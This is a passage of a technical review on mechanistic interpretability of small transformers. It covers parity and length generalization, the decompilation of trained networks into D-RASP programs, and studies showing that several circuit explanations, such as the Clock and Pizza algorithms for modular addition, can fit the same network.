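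*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that C-RASP programs without access to positions can't compute parity. The proof starts with strings that repeat a single symbol. If a condition stops changing beyond some position, its count then either stays fixed or grows by one at every step, so a comparison between weighted sums of such counts eventually settles on one answer. By induction, each program gives the same answer for all long enough strings of the same repeated symbol. It therefore can't distinguish even lengths from odd ones or compute parity, which alternates as ones are added to a string of ones. The paper extends the parity result to programs that can also check, for instance, whether a position is even.

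*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a task is easy to learn just because a short program can solve it. A large network with random weights mixes many computations chaotically, so training might not find a short program even if one exists. The paper also predicts that some ordinary transformer can learn full parity, because its first layer can average the bits. This prediction conflicts less with the RASP conjecture than it might seem to, because Hahn and Rofin's parity networks each learned a single fixed length, whereas the conjecture concerns longer inputs.

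None of this shows whether networks that generalize contain anything like a RASP program. Compilers can turn such programs into weights, but turning weights into programs is harder. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) avoids the problem by training a modified transformer that can be converted directly into a program. Huang and colleagues work with ordinary GPT-2-style networks instead.

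### From attention heads to lines of code

Their dialect, D-RASP, starts with two variables. At each position, `token` is a list with a 1 for the token found there and 0 for every other token, and `pos` does the same for positions. Call these lists $t_j$ and $p_j$ at position $j$, and let $E$ and $P$ be the matrices of token and position embeddings. The residual stream entering the first layer is then $Et_j + Pp_j$. Leaving aside the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, a head's attention score splits into four terms:

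$$s_{ij}=t_i^\top E^\top W_{QK}E\,t_j+t_i^\top E^\top W_{QK}P\,p_j+p_i^\top P^\top W_{QK}E\,t_j+p_i^\top P^\top W_{QK}P\,p_j.$$

Each term becomes a line called a selector. The first scores pairs of tokens, the last scores pairs of positions, and the other two score a token against a position. Together they contain the whole QK circuit. The head's output splits in the same way:

$$\text{output}_i=W_{OV}E\sum_j A_{ij}\,t_j+W_{OV}P\sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j.$$

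The two sums become lines called aggregates. The first records how much total attention each vocabulary token received, which under equal attention is its share of the input. D-RASP multiplies the OV matrix into the matrix of whichever later step reads the aggregate, so the OV matrix has no line of its own. If that step is the unembedding, the product is $W_UW_{OV}E$, the token OV table Gross and colleagues used for their network that finds the largest number.

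Feed-forward layers become element-wise operations, which can be any function of the variables at one position. Lines called projections turn variables into logits. Huang and colleagues prove that the program gives exactly the same outputs as the network, provided that layer normalization is linear. The assumption is that dividing each vector by a fixed constant, instead of its own standard deviation, would barely change the network's behaviour. They support this by citing earlier work in which language models lost little performance when fine-tuned to satisfy it.

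An exact translation isn't yet readable, because every path through the network gets its own variable. With four heads per layer and a separate element-wise operation for each input, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each of the fourth layer's four heads needs a selector for every pair of the 2,000 variables the layer receives, for a total of 16 million selectors. One such network translates into 16,201,616 lines.

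### Cutting the program down

The pruning step gives every connection a gate that training can close. A closed gate replaces the value passing through it with a learned constant, following the optimal ablation of Li and Janson. The constant is the same at every position, so that the program doesn't depend on the input's length. Training penalizes the number of open gates and any change in the network's output probabilities. It also fits the fixed constants for layer normalization.

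Huang and colleagues first prune connections between whole heads and feed-forward layers, so that they don't have to write out millions of lines. They then expand what is left into separate paths, prune those, and finally prune individual selectors. They repeat the process with different penalties and take the shortest program that matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. A program matches on an input if it makes the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training, so where the network is wrong, the program must make the same mistake to match.

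The last step replaces each remaining matrix or function, where possible, with a simple one from a library. One library matrix makes a position attend to tokens equal to its own, and another makes it attend to the position just before it. In the published programs, library items replaced 34% of selectors, 30% of projections and 19% of element-wise operations. People still have to interpret the rest from heat maps or from examples of inputs and outputs.

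### The most frequent character

In the first of the two counting tasks, the network reads a string of letters between a start token and a separator, then must write the letter that occurred most often. The network with the 16-million-line translation and a one-layer network with a 56-line translation both learned this task. Pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs. On the string "obro", the program works as follows.

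| Line | Operation | Result at the separator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)` | o: 2/6; b, r, start and separator: 1/6 each |
| 2 | `logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(q==k))` | o: 3,333; b and r: 1,667; all others: 0 |
| 3 | `prediction = softmax(logits1)` | o |

The empty brackets in line 1 mean that no selector is left, so the head attends equally to all six tokens. Line 2 multiplies each letter's share by 10,000 and uses the result as that letter's logit. The full line also has a rule that ignores the shares of the start token and separator. Without this rule, these two tokens would tie with the letter when the string has length one.

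The program compares only shares, not counts, so its three lines are correct for a string of any length that has a single most frequent letter.

Huang and colleagues also trained ten copies of the one-layer network from different random seeds. Pruning left seven different sets of connections, but all ten networks gave the same program, because a program doesn't specify which head performs the computation.

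### Brackets nested to depth four

The second network reads a string of brackets and must mark, at every position, which symbols could come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. Brackets may nest at most four deep. The network has one layer and two heads, and its program has four lines.

1. `a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)` computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start token.
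2. `new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)` applies the feed-forward layer's function to these shares.
3. `logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))` uses the results directly as logits.
4. `prediction = sigmoid(logits1)` makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each symbol, with a positive logit meaning yes.

No library function matched line 2, so Huang and colleagues inferred what it does from examples. The logits below come from the network.

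| String so far | Shares of "(", ")" and start | Logit for "(" | Logit for ")" | Logit for end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 1 | 270.4 | −95.6 | 246.6 |
| | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 83.4 | −32.7 | 79.6 |
| ( | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 32.9 | 10.3 | −12.5 |
| ( ( ( ( | 0.80, 0, 0.20 | −9.6 | 6.2 | −9.1 |

The start token's share serves as a reference, as in the counting networks of Behrens and colleagues. If $o$, $c$ and $s$ are the three shares, the current depth is $(o-c)/s$. The function allows another opening bracket if $o-c<4s$, a closing bracket if $o>c$, and the end of the string if $o=c$. In the last row, $o-c$ is 0.80, which equals $4s$, so only a closing bracket can follow. The network was trained on strings of up to 50 tokens and got 98.3% of strings with 101 to 150 tokens completely right.

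Four lines of the same form could compute parity, because D-RASP would allow line 2 to check whether the number of ones is odd. But this check needs another comparison for each additional possible count, while the bracket function needs the same few comparisons at every length. The growing number of comparisons limits the counting shortcut of Liu and colleagues.

Huang and colleagues draw the same distinction in a theorem. It covers D-RASP programs that don't use positions, whose matrix entries are logarithms of fractions (or minus infinity), and whose intermediate results are rounded to a fixed number of bits. These programs compute exactly the functions that C-RASP can express, and parity is not one of them. With fixed rounding, the shares for neighbouring counts eventually become indistinguishable.

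### Which networks gave readable programs

Huang and colleagues trained networks with 1, 2 or 4 layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task they kept the network that generalized best, and for some tasks they also kept several others. They counted a network as generalizing if it scored at least 90% on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

| Type of task | Generalized | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
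|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The models generalized on algorithmic tasks that include sorting and copying strings without repeated tokens. The three algorithmic tasks on which they did not generalize are parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated tokens. Each formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, and several of these rules involve evenness or divisibility.

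| Task | What the network must track | Up to 50 tokens | 51–100 | 101–150 | Decompiled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Whether the number of ones is odd | 93.9% | 67.5% | 63.2% | No |
| Tomita 5 | Whether the length and the number of ones are both even | 98.9% | 70.5% | 21.6% | No |
| Tomita 6 | The number of zeros minus the number of ones, modulo 3 | 68.1% | 9.5% | 2.3% | No |
| (aa)* | Whether the length is even | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
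| (aaaa)* | Whether the length is divisible by 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| (abab)* | Position within repetitions of "abab" | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |

The accuracies for parity and the languages aren't comparable, because parity needs one answer per string while the languages need a correct prediction at every position. The parity network had four layers with four heads each. Huang and colleagues chose its strings so that every number of ones was equally likely, so about two fifths of the test strings of 101 to 150 bits had no more than 50 ones. The network had seen those counts in training, which may be why it still beat chance on longer strings.

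The network for (aa)* computes a kind of parity over positions instead of bits. One head attends to the start token and copies its position, which varies because training shifted the positions at random. An element-wise operation combines that position with the current one and allows the string to end only after an even number of tokens. This fits the theory, since C-RASP can't recognize even lengths without information about positions. The random shifts also gave every position vector some training, whereas the even-length networks of Bhattamishra and colleagues had some position vectors that were never trained.

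So the method recovered a program for even length, and none for any task that depends on the parity of the bits.

### No program, or a missed one?

Huang and colleagues argue that one shouldn't expect to decompile a network that fails on longer inputs, because it probably relies on tangled heuristics that no short program describes. They regard the failures to decompile as a finding about transformers rather than a defect of the method. As further evidence, they pruned the networks they had failed to decompile again, this time keeping ordinary layer normalization. Most still needed a large share of their connections to reach a 90% match.

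However, part of the link between readability and generalization comes from the test. Programs had to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a network that fails beyond 50 may behave erratically on the longer inputs. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that scored at least 99.4% on the trained lengths but generalized badly. When programs had to match only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, the method succeeded for three of the six, which shows that these three did contain a simple computation for the lengths they had mastered. For the other three, agreement stayed near zero once layer normalization was made linear.

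The 99.4% cut-off excluded the networks for parity, Tomita 5 and Tomita 6, so it is unknown whether the parity network has a readable program for strings of up to 50 bits.

The five languages where the network generalized but the method produced no program are stronger evidence that the method can miss programs. One is the bracket language with a maximum depth of three. Changing the 4 to a 3 in the depth-four rule solves it, and the network scored 100% at every length tested. The method still failed because it couldn't make layer normalization linear. This network may use a less tidy procedure than the depth-four network, but the failure alone doesn't show that.

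All the failures in the two tables, including parity, occurred at that same stage, and parity networks are especially likely to fail there. The parity networks that Hahn and Rofin trained came to rely increasingly on layer normalization to magnify small differences. A network that magnifies different inputs by very different amounts violates the linear assumption, even if its algorithm is simple. The two-layer parity circuit of Yang and colleagues would probably fail for this reason, even though it was designed by hand and its algorithm is fully known. It uses layer normalization to cancel a factor of $1/n$, which no single constant can do for every length.

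Repeated training runs also weaken the link. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks on which networks had generalized.

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character, more frequent bit, sorting (each) | 10 | 10 |
| Three interleaved majority tasks | 0 | 2 |
| Writing out a range of numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Copying without repeated tokens | 7 | 7 |
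| Reversing without repeated tokens | 8 | 9 |
| Copying without repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |

At least three networks could be turned into programs but did not generalize, and the opposite was true of at least three others. A network's program can also become harder to read while its accuracy stays the same. After 3,300 training steps, one network that copied strings without repeated pairs could be turned into a fairly simple program that added the scores of two separate matches. After further training, the network was no more accurate, but its program had to combine three tokens into a single variable.

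Generalization, the other half of the comparison, is also uncertain because the tests stopped at 150 tokens. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable formula can give, for C-RASP programs in general, the length of training strings needed to guarantee correct answers at every length. The network for brackets nested to depth two made no errors in tests up to 150 tokens, but it gave opening and closing brackets unequal attention, and Huang and colleagues note that such an imbalance may eventually cause errors on longer strings.

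A more informative experiment for parity would be to train a network without layer normalization until it is nearly perfect on short strings, then look for a program that matches it only at those lengths. If the counting-shortcut explanation is right, the program should resemble the one for brackets, with an element-wise function that alternates between odd and even up to the largest count seen in training.

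## When several explanations fit the same network

Suppose a search like the one by Huang and colleagues produced a short program that agreed with a parity network on every test. The network might still not have learned that program, because a different one might pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such alternatives in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that a computer could try almost every explanation.

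### Forty-five thousand readings of one XOR network

The main example from Méloux and colleagues is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each and no attention. They searched for explanations in two ways.

The first approach starts with circuits. The researchers ran every subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to assign each unit in a circuit a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An assignment passed if, for every unit, some threshold on its activation separated the cases where its gate should output 1 from those where it should output 0.

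The second way is to start with an algorithm, such as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and look for units that hold its intermediate values. The test is to swap those values between inputs. Inserting the value of "A or B" on the input 01 into the formula's calculation for 00 changes the answer from 0 to 1. Copying the activations of the corresponding units from the network's run on 01 into its run on 00 should have the same effect. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the formula and the network agree after the swap.

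| Search | Test | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | The circuit computes XOR by itself | 85 circuits |
| Circuit first | Every unit fits its logic gate | 45,543 readings, about 536 per circuit |
| Algorithm first | 100% interchange intervention accuracy | 159 mappings for two formulas, with some for each |

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The search skipped the densest circuits, so the counts of readings are too low. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but still left many.

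### How different the explanations are

These totals include many explanations that hardly differ. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. In the first reading, one first-layer unit computes NAND, which is 1 unless both bits are 1, another computes NOR, which is 1 only if both bits are 0, and a later unit computes the OR of the two. In the third reading, that later unit copies the NAND value. NOR is never 1 when NAND is 0, so the two descriptions agree on every input. If we treat readings as the same when every unit has the same truth table over the four inputs, the 24 reduce to six.

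The remaining differences come from where the thresholds are set. Each of the two first-layer units can be read as NAND with a low threshold and as NOR with a higher one. This is possible only if its activation is highest for 00, lower for 01 and 10, and lowest for 11. Both units therefore track the number of ones, which neither gate fully describes. The search could not find this because it allowed only logic gates.

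The algorithm-first search gave a clearer result on the same network. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four mapped perfectly onto the network. All four compute whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are, and they differ only in negations or redundant steps. The search ruled out "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", which uses different intermediate values. The four remaining formulas amount to one algorithm, essentially the two-bit case of the feed-forward network by Rumelhart and colleagues, which subtracts "at least two ones" from "at least one". The algorithm's location in the network remains ambiguous because either of two units can represent "at least one".

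The causal test narrowed down the algorithm in this network but left several possible formulas and locations. The general problem remains, and there is some evidence of it in larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that it persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) points out that many benchmarks reward recovering a single predefined circuit, so they may hide these alternatives.

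### Different attention, same accuracy

A head's attention pattern can be a misleading guide to the algorithm a transformer uses, as Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They trained two-layer, one-head networks on strings with two kinds of brackets, nested at most four deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network must determine the kind of the last unmatched opening bracket. The textbook method keeps unmatched brackets on a stack, and earlier researchers had found heads that attended to the bracket at the top of the stack.

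Most of the networks that Wen and colleagues trained had no such head, though all reached at least 97% accuracy. Attention also varied widely between networks with different random starts. On one test string, the average squared difference between two networks' attention tables was 2.20 with position vectors and 2.27 without. Purely random attention patterns differed by 2.85.

Their theory explains why so many patterns work. They assume that the first layer supplies only each bracket's kind and depth, and ask what the second layer must do to work at every length. A matched pair has no effect on which brackets can follow, so its contributions have to cancel:

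$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}v_{\text{open}}+e^{s_{\text{close}}}v_{\text{close}}=0.$$

Here $s$ is an attention score and $v$ is a mean-subtracted value vector. To prove the equation, Wen and colleagues insert more and more copies of one pair into a string. If the copies contributed anything, they would eventually outweigh the unmatched bracket's contribution, and layer normalization would leave a vector with no trace of it. Many combinations of scores and values satisfy the equation, even with equal attention, and networks restricted to equal attention exceeded 99% accuracy.

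Attention does not always vary this much. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer's output to match their assumption, the average difference fell to 0.24. They also found that a training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length.

A head with uniform attention in a parity network is weak evidence for the counting shortcut, because the same attention pattern also works for majority and bracket matching. Inspecting a single weight matrix is no more reliable. Wen and colleagues prove that one can prune a large random transformer to approximate either of two different transformers, while keeping any chosen weight matrix identical in both pruned networks. The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not that training produces them.

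For parity, an equivalent of the cancellation test would be to insert two 1s into a string. A running XOR returns to its earlier state after the second 1, whereas a count rises by two.

### The Clock and the Pizza

XOR is addition modulo 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied addition modulo 59 and described two algorithms that networks seemed to learn. Both algorithms place each number $a$ on a circle at angle $wa$.

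The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, as one does when working out what time it will be three hours after ten o'clock. A network that stores sines and cosines has to multiply them to do this, which attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points and finds which slice of the circle it falls in. That requires only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily supply. The ideal logits for an answer $c$ are

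$$\text{Clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad \text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

On a 12-hour dial, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both give 1. The Clock algorithm gives the correct answer a logit of 1 in both cases. The Pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because the midpoint of two numbers far apart on the dial lies near the centre, where the slices are narrow.

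Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell networks apart. They also checked whether making the same small change to either input's embedding has the same effect on a logit, as it would under the Pizza algorithm. Their two main examples were one-layer transformers.

| Measurement | Network with fixed equal attention | Network with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two inputs' gradients | 99.4% | 33.4% |
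| Distance irrelevance (0 if the correct logit depends only on $a-b$) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Their diagnosis | Pizza | Clock |

They then trained networks whose attention was a blend of equal and ordinary weights. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. All of these networks had perfect accuracy on new sums, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed the change. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles.

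For bits, the modulus is 2 and both algorithms become very simple, because 0 and 1 lie at opposite points, +1 and −1. The Clock multiplies these signs, which is the product form of parity. The Pizza averages them, giving 0 if the bits differ and ±1 if they agree, as in Kim and Suzuki's construction. The Pizza handles opposite points poorly for larger even moduli, because their midpoints all fall at the centre even when the sums differ. With modulus 2, only one answer falls there, so a threshold is enough to identify it.

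Later work disputes that trained networks use two different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed hundreds of networks, including the ones Zhong and colleagues published. In both the supposed Clock and Pizza networks, the inputs to groups of hidden units formed a filled disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, rather than the circle the Clock predicts. Each unit's input was close to a sum of one wave in $a$ and another in $b$, so attention had apparently not multiplied the two embeddings. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both networks as running one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

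The disc is good evidence against the Clock's multiplication step. But the two networks differ in their gradients and in how their logits depend on $a-b$. Whether they implement two different algorithms depends on how much detail the definition of an algorithm includes, and further measurements of the same kind won't settle that.

### Stricter causal tests

Méloux and colleagues suggest that causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one, could supply stricter criteria. Under these criteria, an explanation would have to account for all of the network's states, and researchers would have to justify leaving any component out. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory for neural networks.

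*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of how setting a node's value could distinguish between circuits that fit equally well. A network copies its input to two nodes, A and B, and outputs "A or B". Deleting either node leaves every answer unchanged, so A alone and B alone both pass as circuits, and choosing the smallest circuit results in a tie. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but a circuit with only B predicts 0, so that circuit is ruled out. Setting B in the same way rules out the circuit with only A. In a parity network, tests like this would rule out a circuit that includes only one of two redundant counting heads.

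Causal tests also depend on how researchers match an algorithm's variables to a network's internal values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers can use any mathematical map for this matching, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The proof assumes that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that a few milder conditions hold.

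Suppose a parity network works by counting ones, but every input bit can still be recovered from its hidden states. A powerful enough map between those states and a running XOR could recover the bits, compute the XOR itself, and convert each change to the XOR into a hidden state that produces the required answer. The running-XOR explanation would then pass the intervention test even though the map did the computation.

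Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. Language models with random weights matched an algorithm for indirect object identification perfectly, although they couldn't do the task. The second task was to decide whether two comparisons, each between a pair of vectors, have the same result. With single bits in place of vectors, this would be a test for even parity on four bits. Non-linear maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on this task, even in random networks. With linear maps, two of the three candidate algorithms fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier layers, but non-linear maps removed the difference.

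A claim that a parity network keeps a running XOR needs to specify how the network's activations map to that XOR. If swapping a single unit or linear direction changes the answers as the algorithm predicts, the test can rule out rival algorithms. The test rules out very little if it takes a deep network to map the activations to the algorithm.

### Prediction on new inputs

Another reply is to accept that several explanations may fit and to judge each by how well it predicts behaviour on new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this with 270 transformers that classify bracket strings. In the training data, strings either nested properly or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so networks could succeed by comparing the numbers or by checking the nesting. A string such as ")(" distinguishes the two rules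 because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but does not nest properly.

Most networks clearly followed one rule or the other on such strings, and their attention on ordinary strings helped to predict which. Some networks had a head that marked the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones so far, and these networks usually checked the nesting.

However, some of these heads did not help the network follow the rule they predicted. When Li, Kaufmann and colleagues replaced all attention with equal weights, accuracy on the new strings fell in networks whose heads consistently attended to nesting violations. It rose in networks whose heads switched between violations and the other brackets depending on how the string ended. On ordinary strings, the same ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. A head can therefore predict which rule a network follows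 without helping to carry it out, and an ablation's effect on familiar inputs may be a poor guide to its effect on unfamiliar ones.

Comparing predicted answers with actual ones can rule out a running XOR in a parity network that fails on unfamiliar counts, as the networks of Liu and colleagues did. It can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same answer on every input, as with the two hand-built XOR circuits, one using soft detectors and the other a switch.

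A proof of performance, like those of Gross and colleagues, covers every input. If a proof based on a counting explanation guaranteed accuracy near 100%, it would show that the small terms the explanation neglects don't reverse the answer on many untested strings. It would not show that the explanation is unique, because a different one might support an equally good proof.

### Comparing networks instead of explanations

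If many circuits can carry out the same computation, it may be more useful to ask whether two networks share an algorithm than to look for the one correct description of each. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test for this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test doesn't require writing down either interpretation.

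The test first alters components outside a network's circuit, which should produce a variant with the same algorithm. It then measures how well a linear map can predict one network's hidden vectors from another's. The score is 0 if each network always resembles its own variant more than it resembles the other network. The score is 1 if this happens only half the time, because the comparison then can't distinguish the two networks.

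Sun and Toneva first tried this on six hand-written RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. With 100 variants of each program, scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. On indirect object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families.

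A researcher studying parity could compare a trained network with hand-built ones that use known algorithms. If the trained network scored near 0 against many versions of a running-XOR network and high against counting networks, that would be evidence that it counts.

The test still has to identify components outside the circuit, and the two XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues had 85 and 59 candidate circuits. Restricting the test to linear maps avoids the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified, but it can separate networks that many people would group together. One parity network might store the number of ones as $c/n$ and another as $1/c$. Both networks count the ones, but no linear map converts one value into the other for every $c$, so the test could classify their algorithms as different.
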